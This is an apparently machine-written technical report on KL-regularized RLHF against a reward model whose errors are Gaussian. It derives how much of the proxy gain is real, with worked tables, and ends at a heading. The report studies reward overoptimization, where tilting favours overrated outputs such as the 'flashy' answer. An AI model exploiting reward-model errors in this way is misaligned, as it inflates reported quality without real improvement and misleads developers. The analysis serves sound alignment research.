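# KL-regularized optimization with Gaussian and other very light-tailed reward errors

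## What does KL-regularized optimization do to a reward that contains errors?

KL-regularized optimization adjusts a probabilistic model, most often a language model, so that its outputs score higher on some measure without straying far from what the model produced before. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. The technique is best known from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the stage of training in which developers tune a language model towards answers that people prefer. The score in RLHF comes from a second model, which imitates human judgments and gets some of them wrong. When the score rises, it is usually partly because the outputs have improved and partly because they have drifted towards ones that the scoring model overrates. The size of each part depends on how the scoring errors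 are distributed. When quality and the scoring errors are independent and both Gaussian (bell-shaped), there is an exact and fairly simple formula for each part.

### The setting

An RLHF run usually has three phases, which *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) reviews. First, developers fine-tune a pretrained language model on good examples of the task. Next, they show people pairs of answers from that model, ask which is better, and fit a reward model to the choices. Finally, they use reinforcement learning to train the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly.

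Fix a single prompt and consider all the outputs a model might return. The *base policy* π0 is the language model as it stood before the last phase; it gives each output y a probability π0(y). The *proxy reward* U(y) is the reward model's score for y. The *true value* V(y) is how good y really is, on the same scale, and the *error* X(y) is whatever is left over:

U(y) = V(y) + X(y).

In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) split the reward in this way to study which errors a KL penalty can control. Nobody observes V directly, and it may be an average. For example, in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026) give each user their own reward function and take the population mean as the target. They also defend working one prompt at a time, arguing that it is exact for a model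 that can adjust its answers to each prompt separately but only approximate for a real language model, whose parameters affect its answers to all prompts.

We can assume without loss of generality that V and X each have mean zero under the base policy, because adding a constant to every score doesn't change how outputs compare. Reward models have no natural zero, since the usual training method uses only the differences between scores for the same prompt.

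The distance a new policy π has moved from the base policy is

K = KL(π‖π0) = Σ π(y) log[π(y)/π0(y)], summed over all outputs y.

K is measured in nats because the logarithms are natural. It is zero when the two policies agree and positive otherwise. If a policy always returns one output, and the base policy gives that output a probability of one in a thousand, then K = log 1000, or about 6.9 nats. K is infinite if the policy gives any probability to an output that the base policy never produces.

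KL-regularized optimization looks for the policy that maximizes

J(π) = (mean of U under π) − βK.

The *penalty coefficient* β is the price, in units of reward, of one nat of KL. A larger β holds the model closer to its starting point and a smaller one gives it more room to chase reward, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains. Its inverse θ = 1/β measures *optimization strength*. (Some papers use the letter β for this inverse, which is a standing invitation to confusion.)

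According to Kwa and colleagues, the main reason for the KL penalty is that the reward contains errors. A reward model learns from a certain range of text, and the hope is that its errors stay small as long as the new policy keeps producing similar text. The penalty is common, but Wang and colleagues leave it out of their own algorithm and correct the reward instead.

### The optimum, and the cost of missing it

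The maximizer of J has a closed form. Let Z be the mean of exp(U/β) under the base policy, suppose for now that Z is finite, and define the policy

π⋆(y) = π0(y) exp(U(y)/β) / Z.

Dividing by Z makes the probabilities sum to one. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives, for every output that the base policy can produce,

U(y) = β log[π⋆(y)/π0(y)] + β log Z.

Now substitute this for U in J(π), where π is any policy whatever. The mean of U turns into a mean of log-ratios, log π0(y) appears twice with opposite signs and cancels, and what remains is

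J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π‖π⋆).

The first term does not depend on π. A KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when the two distributions coincide. So π⋆ is the unique optimum, with value β log Z, and any other policy π falls short by exactly β KL(π‖π⋆).

Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, give essentially this proof, with the inverse convention for β. Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, derives the same optimum from a more general identity and traces the optimum's history. Physicists know it as the Boltzmann distribution, control theorists reached it in the 2000s, and the language-model literature largely rediscovered it. Statisticians call the reweighting *exponential tilting*.

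In a tilted policy, raising an output's reward by β multiplies its odds against any other output by e, about 2.7. An output with base probability zero stays at zero however high its reward. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets the base policy as a prior, exp(U/β) as the weight of the evidence, and π⋆ as the posterior. The reward need not come from people. Tomihari and Sato (2026), in *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation*, use the model's own log-probability as the reward, and tilting then raises every base probability to the power 1 + 1/β and renormalizes.

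No one trains a language model by evaluating this formula, because Z is a sum over an astronomical number of possible responses. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early application of the method to text, used Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. The policy generates an output y, which receives the score U(y) − β log[π(y)/π0(y)], and PPO adjusts the policy's parameters to favor outputs with higher scores. J is the average score. The experiments either kept β constant or varied it during training to hold K near a chosen target.

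The theory text *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that PPO only approximately optimizes the objective. The exact optimum π⋆ is still useful because, by the shortfall identity, a policy that comes within δ of the best attainable J lies within δ/β nats of π⋆. If a run is near-optimal, the formula for π⋆ therefore describes the resulting policy well, though the same δ allows a larger difference as β shrinks.

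### A case with three outputs

Suppose the base policy has only three possible outputs for some prompt: a plain answer, a careful one, and a flashy one that sounds better than it is. The reward model slightly underrates the careful answer and badly overrates the flashy one.

| Output | Base probability | True value V | Error X | Proxy reward U | Probability at β = 1 | Probability at β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
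| Plain | 0.60 | −0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | 0.28 | 0.07 |
| Careful | 0.30 | 1.0 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Flashy | 0.10 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.34 | 0.66 |

The last two columns follow from the formula. At β = 1, multiplying the three base probabilities by exp(−0.5), exp(0.5) and exp(1.5) gives 0.364, 0.495 and 0.448. These add up to Z = 1.307, and dividing each by Z gives the probabilities in the table.

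V, X and U all average zero under the base policy, so their means after tilting are also their gains. At β = 1, the *proxy gain* (the rise in the mean of U) is 0.56, the *true gain* (the rise in the mean of V) is 0.24, and the KL divergence from the base policy is 0.30 nats. At β = 0.5, the proxy gain is 1.09, the true gain is 0.23, and the KL divergence is 1.06 nats. Halving β nearly doubles the proxy gain but slightly lowers the true gain, so all of the additional proxy reward is error. As β approaches zero, the probability of the flashy answer approaches one and the true gain approaches zero.

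The tilt in the formula depends only on U, so a point of error raises an output's probability exactly as much as a point of true value does. Cases differ in which outputs have errors, how large the errors are, and how much probability the base policy gives to those outputs.

The shortfall identity holds for the same numbers. At β = 1 the optimum has J = log 1.307, or about 0.27. A policy that always returned the flashy answer would have the highest possible proxy reward, 1.5, but its KL divergence from the base policy would be log 10 = 2.30, so its J would be −0.80. This is 1.07 below the optimum, which equals −log 0.343, the KL divergence of that policy from π⋆. Always taking the top score is therefore worse under this objective than keeping the base policy, which has J = 0.

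### What a distribution of errors is a distribution over

Three outputs are too few to have Gaussian errors. The term "Gaussian errors" makes sense for a real model because it has a vast number of outputs, but the term is easy to misread.

For a given reward model and output y, the error X(y) is a fixed number. The randomness comes from sampling y from the base policy. "Gaussian error" means that a histogram of X(y) over many such samples has the shape of a bell curve. The error distribution therefore depends on both the reward model and the base policy, and the same reward model can have a different error distribution on text from another source. Optimization does not change the error of any output, only how often each output is sampled.

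Noise drawn afresh each time an output is scored is much less harmful than a fixed error. Wang and colleagues show that when the reward function is itself random, a policy's expected reward depends only on the mean reward of each output. Fresh noise with mean zero therefore doesn't change J. It may slow training, but it doesn't move the optimum. A fixed error doesn't average out, because an output that the reward model overrates by 1.5 receives the extra 1.5 every time it is sampled.

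The reward error X is also distinct from the inconsistency of the people who compare answers. The usual model of annotators, the Bradley-Terry model, treats their choices as noisy. The chance that a person prefers one answer to another is a logistic function of the difference between the answers' underlying rewards, so with a difference of 1, the better answer wins about 73 percent of the time. This noise is in the data used to train the reward model. It can contribute to X, since a finite number of noisy comparisons determines the rewards only approximately, but the distribution of X need not resemble the noise in the annotators' choices. The errors are fixed once the reward model is trained, before anyone optimizes a policy against it.

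### Why the tail matters

The upper tail of a distribution is the part far above the mean, and its weight at a level x is the probability of exceeding x. A Gaussian's tail thins very fast. About one draw in 44 lies more than two standard deviations above the mean, one in 32,000 more than four, and one in a billion more than six. For an exponential distribution with the same standard deviation, about one draw in 150 lies more than four standard deviations above the mean, and one in 1,100 more than six.

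Such rare outputs hardly affect an average taken under the base policy, but a tilt can make them common. Dandapanthula and colleagues show this with a small model in which the base policy returns a bad output with probability ε and a good one almost always. The true reward is 0 for good outputs and −1 for bad ones, while an automated judge gives good outputs 0 and bad ones a positive score γ. With ε = 1 percent and γ = 1, the judge's mean squared error over the base policy's outputs is only 0.04, and an audit of a few dozen of those outputs could easily miss the problem. The tilted policy returns a bad output 2.7 percent of the time at β = 1, 60 percent at β = 0.2, and more than 99 percent at β = 0.1.

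When rewards are unbounded, the tail also determines whether an optimum exists. The derivation above assumed that Z, the base policy's mean of exp(U/β), is finite, and Dymetman makes this an explicit condition. Since exp(u/β) grows exponentially with the reward u, the probability of large rewards must shrink fast enough to compensate. If U is Gaussian, Z is finite for every β, because the log density falls with the square of u while the log of the tilting factor rises only linearly. The tilted distribution is then the same Gaussian shifted up by its variance divided by β. If the tail of U instead falls like exp(−cu), Z is finite only for β greater than 1/c. Below that value, the reweighted probabilities have no finite total and J has no upper limit.

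A language model with a limit on output length has finitely many outputs, so its rewards are bounded and Z is finite at any β. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge this and count a reward or error as effectively heavy-tailed if it reaches large enough values and a heavy-tailed distribution fits it well over its range. Similarly, calling errors Gaussian means that a Gaussian approximates their histogram over the outputs that exist. This approximation fails when β is small enough, because the tilted policy is then concentrated on the few highest-scoring outputs and there are no higher-scoring ones to move to. If rewards are unbounded, heavy-tailed errors, whose tails fall more slowly than every exponential, make Z infinite at every β. This report covers light-tailed errors, especially Gaussian errors and others whose tails fall faster than every exponential.

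## How far does tilting move a Gaussian error, and what does it cost?

A line of algebra shows what tilting does to a Gaussian error. Suppose that X has mean zero and standard deviation σ over the base policy's outputs, so that its density at x is proportional to exp(−x²/(2σ²)). Tilting multiplies the density by exp(x/β), and completing the square in the exponent gives

−x²/(2σ²) + x/β = −(x − σ²/β)²/(2σ²) + σ²/(2β²).

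The last term does not contain x, so it disappears when we normalize, leaving the density of a Gaussian with mean σ²/β and variance σ². The tilt shifts the whole distribution up by σ²/β without changing its width.

Halving β doubles the shift, but doubling σ quadruples it. A wider distribution has outputs further from the mean, and the tilt multiplies the probability of those outputs by a larger factor. Together, these effects make the shift proportional to the variance.

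Tilting leaves the width of the Gaussian error unchanged, however small β becomes, only because the error is part of the reward itself and the exponent is linear in it. A quadratic exponent can change the width. In *How to Guide Your Flow*, Huang, Lin and colleagues (2026) work out a case where the outputs are Gaussian with variance σ² and the reward is minus the squared distance from a target. Tilting then divides the variance of the outputs by 1 + 2σ²/β, so with σ = 1 and β = 1 it falls to a third.

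### An older use of the same transform

The Gaussian shift is a special case of a rule for any distribution that can be tilted. With θ = 1/β as before, let ψ(θ) be the *cumulant generating function* of X, which is the logarithm of the mean of exp(θX) under the base policy. Its first derivative at θ is the mean of X after tilting, and its second derivative is the variance after tilting. For a Gaussian, completing the square gives ψ(θ) = θ²σ²/2. The first derivative is then θσ², which is the shift found above, and the second derivative is σ² at every θ.

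Cramér (1938), in *On a new limit theorem in probability theory*, derived both formulas, and a footnote credits the actuary F. Esscher with a similar transformation in 1932. Esscher worked on insurance risk, where an insurer wants to know the probability that total claims will exceed some level far above the average. The usual Gaussian approximation to a sum is accurate near the average but poor far from it. As *Notes on risk theory* (2011) explains, the solution is to tilt the distribution until its mean equals that level, apply the Gaussian approximation there, and convert the answer back. Actuaries use the tilted distribution only to calculate the probability of rare events, but an RLHF run produces a model that makes those events common.

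The distributions that tilting generates from a single starting point form what statisticians later called an *exponential family*. Each member has a *natural parameter*. *Reward Tilting via Semantic Noising* (Karczewski, Blohm and colleagues, 2026) shows in an appendix that tilting by a reward that is linear in the family's defining statistic adds to this parameter. For Gaussians with a fixed variance σ², the natural parameter is the mean divided by σ². Tilting adds 1/β to it, so the mean rises by σ²/β.

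### True value and error together

Now let V and X both be Gaussian under the base policy, with standard deviations σ_V and σ_X, and let them be independent. Independence means that their joint density is a product, f(v)g(x). The tilting factor is a product too, because U = V + X:

exp(U/β) = exp(V/β) · exp(X/β).

The tilted joint density is therefore f(v)exp(v/β) times g(x)exp(x/β), up to a constant. Each variable undergoes its own tilt, as though the other were absent, and the two are still independent afterwards. It follows that

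true gain = σ_V²/β, and the rise in the mean error = σ_X²/β.

At a given β, the true gain does not depend on σ_X, so a proxy with very large errors produces the same true gain as a perfect one.

Tilting gives overrated outputs much more of the probability, but they don't crowd out the good ones. Because error is independent of quality, the outputs with any particular error, say 3, start with the same mix of good and bad as the outputs with any other error. Within each such group, the tilt multiplies the odds of an output against another that is one unit worse by exp(1/β). So probability moves from groups with low error to groups with high error, but quality improves by the same amount in every group.

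The factorization needs independence but not Gaussian distributions. Kwa and colleagues use independence and light tails to prove that the mean of V grows without limit as β approaches zero, provided that V has no upper bound. In the Gaussian case, the formula also shows that the true gain is inversely proportional to β.

### The cost in KL

The errors do have a cost, which appears in the KL divergence. By the formula for the optimum, the log-ratio of the new probability of an output to its old one is U/β − log Z. K is the mean of this quantity under the tilted policy. Write σ_U² = σ_V² + σ_X² for the variance of the proxy reward. The mean of U after tilting is σ_U²/β, and log Z = σ_U²/(2β²), so

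K = σ_U²/β² − σ_U²/(2β²) = (σ_V² + σ_X²)/(2β²).

The ratio of an output's new probability to its old one depends only on its proxy reward, so nothing else about the outputs affects K. Karczewski and colleagues also find that K is half the variance of the exponent, and they show that the divergence is equal in both directions, which is unusual for KL.

The tilted policy's KL divergence from the base policy is the sum of σ_V²/(2β²), which would be there even with a perfect proxy, and σ_X²/(2β²), which comes from the errors. The second term is also the KL divergence between the policy that the proxy produces and the one that the true value would produce at the same β. This follows from a result by Karczewski and colleagues, who prove that when two rewards are jointly Gaussian, the KL divergence between the policies tilted by them is half the variance of the difference between the exponents.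 Here the exponents are U/β and V/β, which differ by X/β.

If errors never exceed some size ε, the same divergence is at most 2ε/β, according to *Trust Region Q Adjoint Matching* (Dong, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a paper on training control policies against a learned estimate of future reward. Gaussian errors have no maximum size, and the divergence for them grows as 1/β².

How much the extra KL matters depends on how the developer sets the penalty. If β is fixed, independent Gaussian errors move the policy further from the base policy but do not reduce the true gain. If the developer instead adjusts β to hold K at a target, as some early RLHF experiments did, larger errors require a larger β, which reduces the true gain.

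### The square-root law

The proxy gain is σ_U²/β and K is σ_U²/(2β²). Eliminating β gives

proxy gain = σ_U √(2K) = √(σ_V² + σ_X²) · √(2K).

To double the proxy gain, the policy has to move four times as far in KL. No other way of spending the same KL does better. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, have a short proof, which in the present notation starts from the fact that no policy can push the objective J above β log Z. With Gaussian rewards this means that

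proxy gain ≤ βK + σ_U²/(2β)

for any policy at divergence K and for every positive β. The left side does not involve β, so we may choose the value that makes the right side smallest. That value is σ_U/√(2K), and the bound becomes σ_U√(2K), which the tilted policy attains.

The upper bound also holds for any *sub-Gaussian* reward, meaning one whose cumulant generating function is never above that of a Gaussian with variance σ². Mroueh (2024) proves this in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* and offers it as an explanation of the square-root curves that experimenters had measured. On his account, the limit comes from the tail of the reward under the base policy, so a better training algorithm cannot exceed it, though a reward with a fatter tail could.

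*Post-Training at the Edge of Detectability* (2026) reverses the argument, starting from the square-root bound σ√(2k), subtracting the penalty βk, and maximizing the difference over the divergence k. The maximum is σ²/(2β), reached at k = σ²/(2β²). For Gaussian rewards, these are the exact optimum of J and the exact K. The proxy gain is σ²/β, so the penalty is half the gain at every β.

Differentiating σ_U√(2K) with respect to K gives the slope of the square-root curve, σ_U/√(2K), which equals β at the optimum. Proxy reward therefore rises there at a rate of β per nat. The objective J subtracts β for each nat, so if proxy reward rose faster than that, the policy could improve J by moving further. The result does not depend on Gaussian rewards. Dong and colleagues show for any bounded reward that as θ increases, K rises at a rate of θ times the variance of the reward under the tilted policy.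 The mean reward rises at a rate equal to that variance, so it gains 1/θ, or β, per nat.

### A worked example

Suppose σ_V = 1 and σ_X = 2, so the errors are typically twice as large as the real differences in quality. The variance of U is then 5.

| β | True gain | Rise in mean error | Proxy gain | KL due to V | KL due to X | Total K (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 2.5 | 0.125 | 0.5 | 0.625 |
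| 1 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 0.5 | 2 | 2.5 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 8 | 10 | 2 | 8 | 10 |

Halving β doubles every gain and quadruples the divergence. In every row, one fifth of the proxy gain is real. At β = 0.5, the square-root law gives a proxy gain of √5 · √20 = 10, as expected. Going from 10 nats to 11 would add about 0.49 to the proxy gain, close to the predicted 0.5, whereas the first nat added 3.16.

With a perfect proxy, β = 0.5 would have given the same true gain of 2 with K at only 2 nats. If K were allowed to reach 10 nats, β could have been lowered to 0.22, for a gain of 4.47. At equal K, the errors therefore remove more than half of the attainable improvement.

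We can also score each policy by replacing U with V in the objective and keeping the penalty. At β = 0.5, the policy tilted by the true value scores 2 − 0.5 · 2 = 1. The policy tilted by the proxy scores 2 − 0.5 · 10 = −3, which is below the base policy's zero, even though the mean true value of its outputs is 2 higher than the base policy's. Whether the run was a mistake depends on whether β measures a real harm from moving away from the base policy or is only a setting that the developer chose to keep training stable.

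The new policy's outputs would also be very unusual under the base policy. After tilting at β = 0.5, the average output is two standard deviations above the base mean in true value and four in error. The average proxy reward is 10, which the base policy exceeds about once in 260,000 samples. A histogram of ten thousand rewards sampled from the base policy would almost certainly contain none that high, so even if it looked perfectly Gaussian, it would not test the part of the curve that the last row of the table depends on.

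### Weak optimization of other rewards

When the penalty is strong enough, the Gaussian formulas for proxy gain and the KL divergence K are approximately right for almost any reward distribution. *Steered Not Stirred* (2026) expands the tilt of a bounded reward in powers of the optimization strength θ. To leading order, the gain is the variance times θ, and K is half the variance times θ². Skewness and higher-order features of the distribution enter only in later terms.

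The plain, careful and flashy answers from earlier provide a check on the Gaussian formulas, since a distribution with only three values is far from Gaussian. The variance of their proxy reward is 0.45. At β = 5, the formulas predict a proxy gain of 0.090 and a divergence of 0.0090 nats, and the exact values are 0.096 and 0.0098. At β = 0.5, the predicted gain is 0.90 and the exact gain is 1.09. At β = 0.1, the predicted gain is 4.5, three times the highest reward among the three answers.

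## What fraction of the proxy gain is real?

When value and error are independent and Gaussian, the true gain is σ_V²/β and the proxy gain is (σ_V² + σ_X²)/β. Dividing the first by the second cancels β and leaves the *real fraction*

λ = σ_V²/(σ_V² + σ_X²).

λ is the share of the variance in proxy reward that comes from real differences in quality. It depends on the reward model and the base policy, but not on the strength of the optimization. In the running example, σ_V = 1 and σ_X = 2, so λ is 0.2, and a fifth of the proxy gain was real at every β.

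### The slope of true value on proxy reward

The same number tells us what to expect of a single output. Suppose that an output has proxy reward u. If its true value is v, its error must be u − v, so the density of v given u is proportional to

exp(−v²/(2σ_V²) − (u − v)²/(2σ_X²)).

Completing the square in v gives a Gaussian with variance (1 − λ)σ_V² and mean

E[V | U = u] = λu.

So λ is the slope of the regression line of V on U. The usual formula for that slope, covariance over variance, gives the same value. The covariance of V and U is σ_V², because an independent error adds nothing to it, and the variance of U is σ_V² + σ_X². In the running example, outputs with a proxy reward of 10 have an average true value of 2, with a standard deviation of about 0.9.

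The base policy's regression line also holds for the optimized policy, because tilting multiplies the probabilities of all outputs with the same proxy reward by the same factor. This changes how often each proxy reward occurs, but not the mix of good and bad outputs at that reward. Averaging λu over the new distribution of proxy rewards therefore gives a true gain of λ times the proxy gain, as it would for any other procedure that selects on proxy reward alone.

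Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, describe this as optimization being split between true value and noise in proportion to their variances. They prove that the linear rule is exact when both are Gaussian, and nearly right when the true value is Gaussian and the noise stays within a narrow band. Under this rule, the average true value never falls as the proxy reward rises. It did fall in their experiments, so they concluded that either the noise had some other distribution or a different kind of failure was also present.

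### Regression to the mean and the optimizer's curse

Students with the top marks in one exam tend to score closer to the average in the next, because a top mark usually reflects both ability and luck, and the luck doesn't carry over. Statisticians call this regression to the mean, and E[V | U = u] = λu is its simplest mathematical form.

Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, consider an analyst who estimates the value of several options and a manager who picks the one with the highest estimate. Suppose three options are all worth exactly zero, and the estimates have independent Gaussian errors with a standard deviation of one. The winning estimate then averages 0.85, so the manager should expect to be disappointed by that much. With thirty options, the expected disappointment is about two standard deviations, according to a textbook passage quoted in *The Optimizer's Curse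 and How to Beat It*. The options in this example don't differ in true value, so λ is zero and the manager selects only for error.

This happens even when the estimates are unbiased, meaning that the estimates for an option of true value v average v. The manager knows the estimate, not the true value, and among options with a given high estimate u, the true values average less than u. Smith and Winkler propose stating a prior distribution for the true values, combining it with each estimate by Bayes' rule, and choosing the option with the highest posterior mean. With a Gaussian prior centred on zero and Gaussian errors, the posterior mean is λ times the estimate.

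One reader of the essay objected that the right prior is not obvious. This is a serious problem for a one-off business decision but much less of one here, because the prior is the distribution of true value over the base policy's outputs. A developer can estimate it by sampling as many outputs as they like and having some of them judged.

If every estimate is equally reliable, shrinking them all by the same factor leaves their order unchanged, so the manager picks the same option but expects less from it. The order can change if some estimates are noisier than others. Suppose σ_V = 1 again, and a reward model scores one kind of answer with an error of standard deviation 0.5 and another kind with an error of standard deviation 2. The expected true value is then 1.6 for an answer of the first kind that scores 2, but only 1 for an answer of the second kind that scores 5.

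The curse weakens as the options' true values spread further apart. Smith and Winkler (2007) later corrected some of their simulated numbers, but this pattern remained. Tilting at a fixed KL divergence behaves the same way. At 10 nats, the mean error in the running example rises by 8. If σ_V were 4 instead of 1, it would rise by only 4, because more of the KL would go towards real differences in value.

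### Is this Goodhart's law?

Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse when people use them for control. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) sort such failures into four kinds. They model the *regressional* kind with the setup used here, in which the metric equals the goal plus Gaussian noise, so selecting for a high metric also selects for noise. They regard this effect as the most fundamental of the four and impossible to avoid with any inexact metric.

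*Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of open problems in the theory of agents, instead treats regressional Goodhart as the easiest kind to beat, because Bayes' rule corrects for it. The two verdicts are compatible, because replacing u by λu gives an unbiased forecast of an output's quality but can't distinguish a good output from an overrated one with the same score. *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* questions whether the regressional kind belongs under Goodhart's law at all, because it amounts to this leftover error, which is irreducible when the correlation is imperfect.

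This complaint has some merit, because Manheim and Garrabrant define a Goodhart effect as a collapse, under optimization, of the statistical relationship between proxy and goal. Tilting a pair of jointly Gaussian variables shifts their means but doesn't change their variances or covariance. The correlation between V and U therefore stays at √λ for every β, so the relationship hasn't collapsed, and the mistake is expecting the goal to rise as much as the proxy.

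### Three ways to compare with a perfect proxy

How much gain we lose to the errors depends on what we hold fixed. If only a fifth of the proxy gain is real, that doesn't necessarily mean we lost four fifths of the gain we could have had.

At equal β, they cost nothing in true value, but the proxy uses 1/λ times as much KL as a perfect reward.

At equal KL divergence, the proxy gives √λ times the true gain of a perfect reward. By the square-root law, the proxy gain is σ_U√(2K), and λ of it is real. Since λσ_U = √λ · σ_V,

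true gain = √λ · σ_V√(2K),

and with a perfect reward it would be σ_V√(2K). In the example √λ is about 0.45, which accounts for the true gain of 2 instead of 4.47 at 10 nats. A better training algorithm can't close this gap. For any policy that selects on proxy reward alone, the true gain is λ times the proxy gain, and no policy at divergence K can push the proxy gain above σ_U√(2K).

The factor λ is the ratio of the true gain to the gain that the reward model reports for the same policy. It is always lower than the ratio of the true gain to what a perfect reward would have given for the same KL. With λ = 0.8, a fifth of the reported improvement is spurious, but the policy still achieves 89 percent of the gain from a perfect reward.

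### When the KL divergence is a real cost

Scored by its mean true value minus βK, the policy in the running example came out at −3 for β = 0.5. Charging for KL in this way makes sense if moving away from the base policy does real harm, perhaps because the model loses abilities that the reward doesn't measure. In general, the score of a policy tilted by the proxy is

σ_V²/β − (σ_V² + σ_X²)/(2β) = (σ_V² − σ_X²)/(2β).

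The base policy scores zero, and optimizing the proxy makes the score negative whenever σ_X exceeds σ_V, or equivalently whenever λ is below one half. A smaller β then makes the score more negative, because the gain and the loss both scale with 1/β.

The policy tilted by V reaches the best attainable score, σ_V²/(2β). The *regret*, the shortfall from this score, is therefore σ_X²/(2β), or 4 in the example. By the shortfall identity, the regret is also β times the KL divergence between the two tilted policies.

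The regret depends on the errors only through their variance under the base policy, which is special to the Gaussian case. Karczewski and colleagues prove that, for any two rewards, the divergence is a weighted average of the error variance along a path of policies from the one tilted by V to the one tilted by U. Tilting does not change the variance of an independent Gaussian error, so every policy on the path has the same error variance as the base policy.

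In the earlier model with rare bad outputs, a judge overrates one output in a hundred by 2 points. The error variance is 0.04 under the base policy, but it rises to 1 at the point on the path where half of the outputs are bad. To allow for such cases, Dandapanthula and colleagues bound the regret by 1/(2β) times the error variance on some chosen set of samples, multiplied by a *coverage factor*, which is the largest ratio of an output's probability under a policy on the path to its probability of being sampled. When the reward is exactly Gaussian and the samples come from the base policy, this ratio has no upper limit, so the bound is infinite, while the true regret equals what the bound would give with a coverage factor of one.

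### Shrinking the reward

If the developer knows λ, they can avoid the negative score. Suppose that they multiply the proxy reward by some constant c before optimizing it. The true gain becomes cσ_V²/β and the divergence becomes c²σ_U²/(2β²), so the score is

cσ_V²/β − c²σ_U²/(2β).

This is a parabola in c, with zeros at c = 0 and c = 2λ and a peak at c = λ. The uncorrected proxy has c = 1, which is beyond the second zero when λ < 1/2.

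The best multiplier turns U into λU, the expected true value of an output given its proxy reward. A reward with this property is *calibrated*. Since the tilt depends only on the ratio of reward to penalty, shrinking the reward by λ is the same as keeping U and raising the penalty coefficient from β to β/λ. The score is then λσ_V²/(2β), which is a fraction λ of the best attainable and is never negative. For the example, with each nat costing 0.5:

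| Reward used for tilting | True gain | Gain in the reward used | KL divergence (nats) | True gain minus KL cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True value V | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Raw proxy U | 2 | 10 | 10 | −3 |
| Calibrated proxy 0.2U | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

In the last row, the gain the developer sees equals the true gain. No policy that selects on proxy reward alone has a higher true score. The mean true value of such a policy equals its mean of λU, so its true score is the ordinary KL-regularized objective for the reward λU, and the tilt by λU/β is the unique optimum of that objective.

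Calibration also lowers the true gain, from 2 to 0.4. This is worthwhile if each nat of KL divergence really does as much harm as losing 0.5 units of true reward, but not if the penalty is only there to keep training stable. If a developer adjusts β to hold the KL divergence at a target, U and λU produce the same policy, so calibration only corrects the predicted gain, from 10 to 2 at 10 nats.

### How far from the ideal policy?

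Karczewski and colleagues have a result about approximate rewards that is easy to misapply here. When the true and approximate rewards are jointly Gaussian, the divergence between their tilted policies is 1 − R² times the divergence between the base policy and the ideal one. With an R² of 0.9, tilting by the approximation would remove 90 percent of the original divergence.

Their R² is one minus the ratio of the variance of the difference between the two rewards to the variance of the true reward. This equals the squared correlation only if the approximation is calibrated. For λU, the difference V − λU has variance (1 − λ)σ_V², so R² = λ. In the example, the ideal policy is 2 nats from the base policy, and the calibrated policy is 1.6 nats from the ideal one. At 0.5 per nat, those 1.6 nats account for the 0.8 gap between the scores of 1 and 0.2 in the table.

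For the raw proxy, the difference is the whole error X, which has variance 4, so R² = 1 − 4 = −3. Optimization therefore quadruples the divergence from the ideal policy, to 8 nats. The squared correlation between U and V is 0.2 in both cases, and using it in place of R² for the raw proxy would wrongly predict that tilting had brought the model slightly closer to the ideal.

*Steered Not Stirred* gives a similar result for weak optimization without the Gaussian assumption. Its method fits a combination of several proxy scores to a small set of trusted scores. To leading order in θ, the divergence between the ideal policy and the one tilted by such a combination is θ²/2 times the mean squared error of the fit, so minimizing squared error with ordinary regression also minimizes the divergence to that order. The best fit is the expected true value given all the proxy scores. *Steered Not Stirred*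 shows that fitting can't reduce the error below the variance in true value that these scores leave unexplained, which is 0.8 in the running example.

Lowering the floor requires better information, which extra proxies can provide. Averaging k reward models whose errors are independent and equally large divides the error variance by k. In the example, this raises λ from 0.2 with one model to 0.33 with two, 0.5 with four, and 0.8 with sixteen. But averaging doesn't reduce errors that all the models share, and reward models trained on the same comparisons are likely to share many of them.

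### Estimating λ from trusted labels

We can't estimate λ from proxy scores alone, because their variance is σ_V² + σ_X² and more scores only give a better estimate of that sum. Reward model scores come without a standard error, unlike the experiments to which statisticians usually apply shrinkage. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2025), for instance, puts a Gaussian prior on the true effects of online experiments and allows the amount of shrinkage to differ between them. The number of users in each experiment is known, so its standard error gives a rough estimate of the noise.

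The developer therefore needs labels from a source they trust, such as careful experts. They can sample outputs from the base policy, have the experts rate each one on the scale of V, and regress the ratings on the proxy rewards. The slope estimates λ. Its standard error is the residual standard deviation divided by σ_U√n, or 0.4/√n in the example, so 100 labels would give 0.2 ± 0.04. Noise in the ratings does not bias the slope if it averages zero at every level of proxy reward, but the developer then needs more labels for the same precision. The squared correlation is a less reliable guide because rating noise lowers it.

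A slope of one would mean that the reward is already calibrated. Value and error would then not be independent, because the errors of a calibrated reward are negatively correlated with true value.

λ can also be estimated from comparisons between two answers, which experts often find easier than rating one. This works because the expected difference in true value between two answers to a prompt is λ times the difference in their proxy rewards. Gao and colleagues calibrated their reward models in roughly this way. For each one, they chose the multiplier that best predicted the preferences of the larger model that stood in for human judges. But if preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, the fitted multiplier is somewhat below λ, because the true difference varies around its expected value, which flattens the curve relating preference probability to the difference in proxy reward. In the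 running example, the multiplier would be about 0.16 instead of 0.2. *Steered Not Stirred* treats the general form of this mismatch as an extra source of error when the feedback consists of rankings.

### Why labels on typical outputs are not enough

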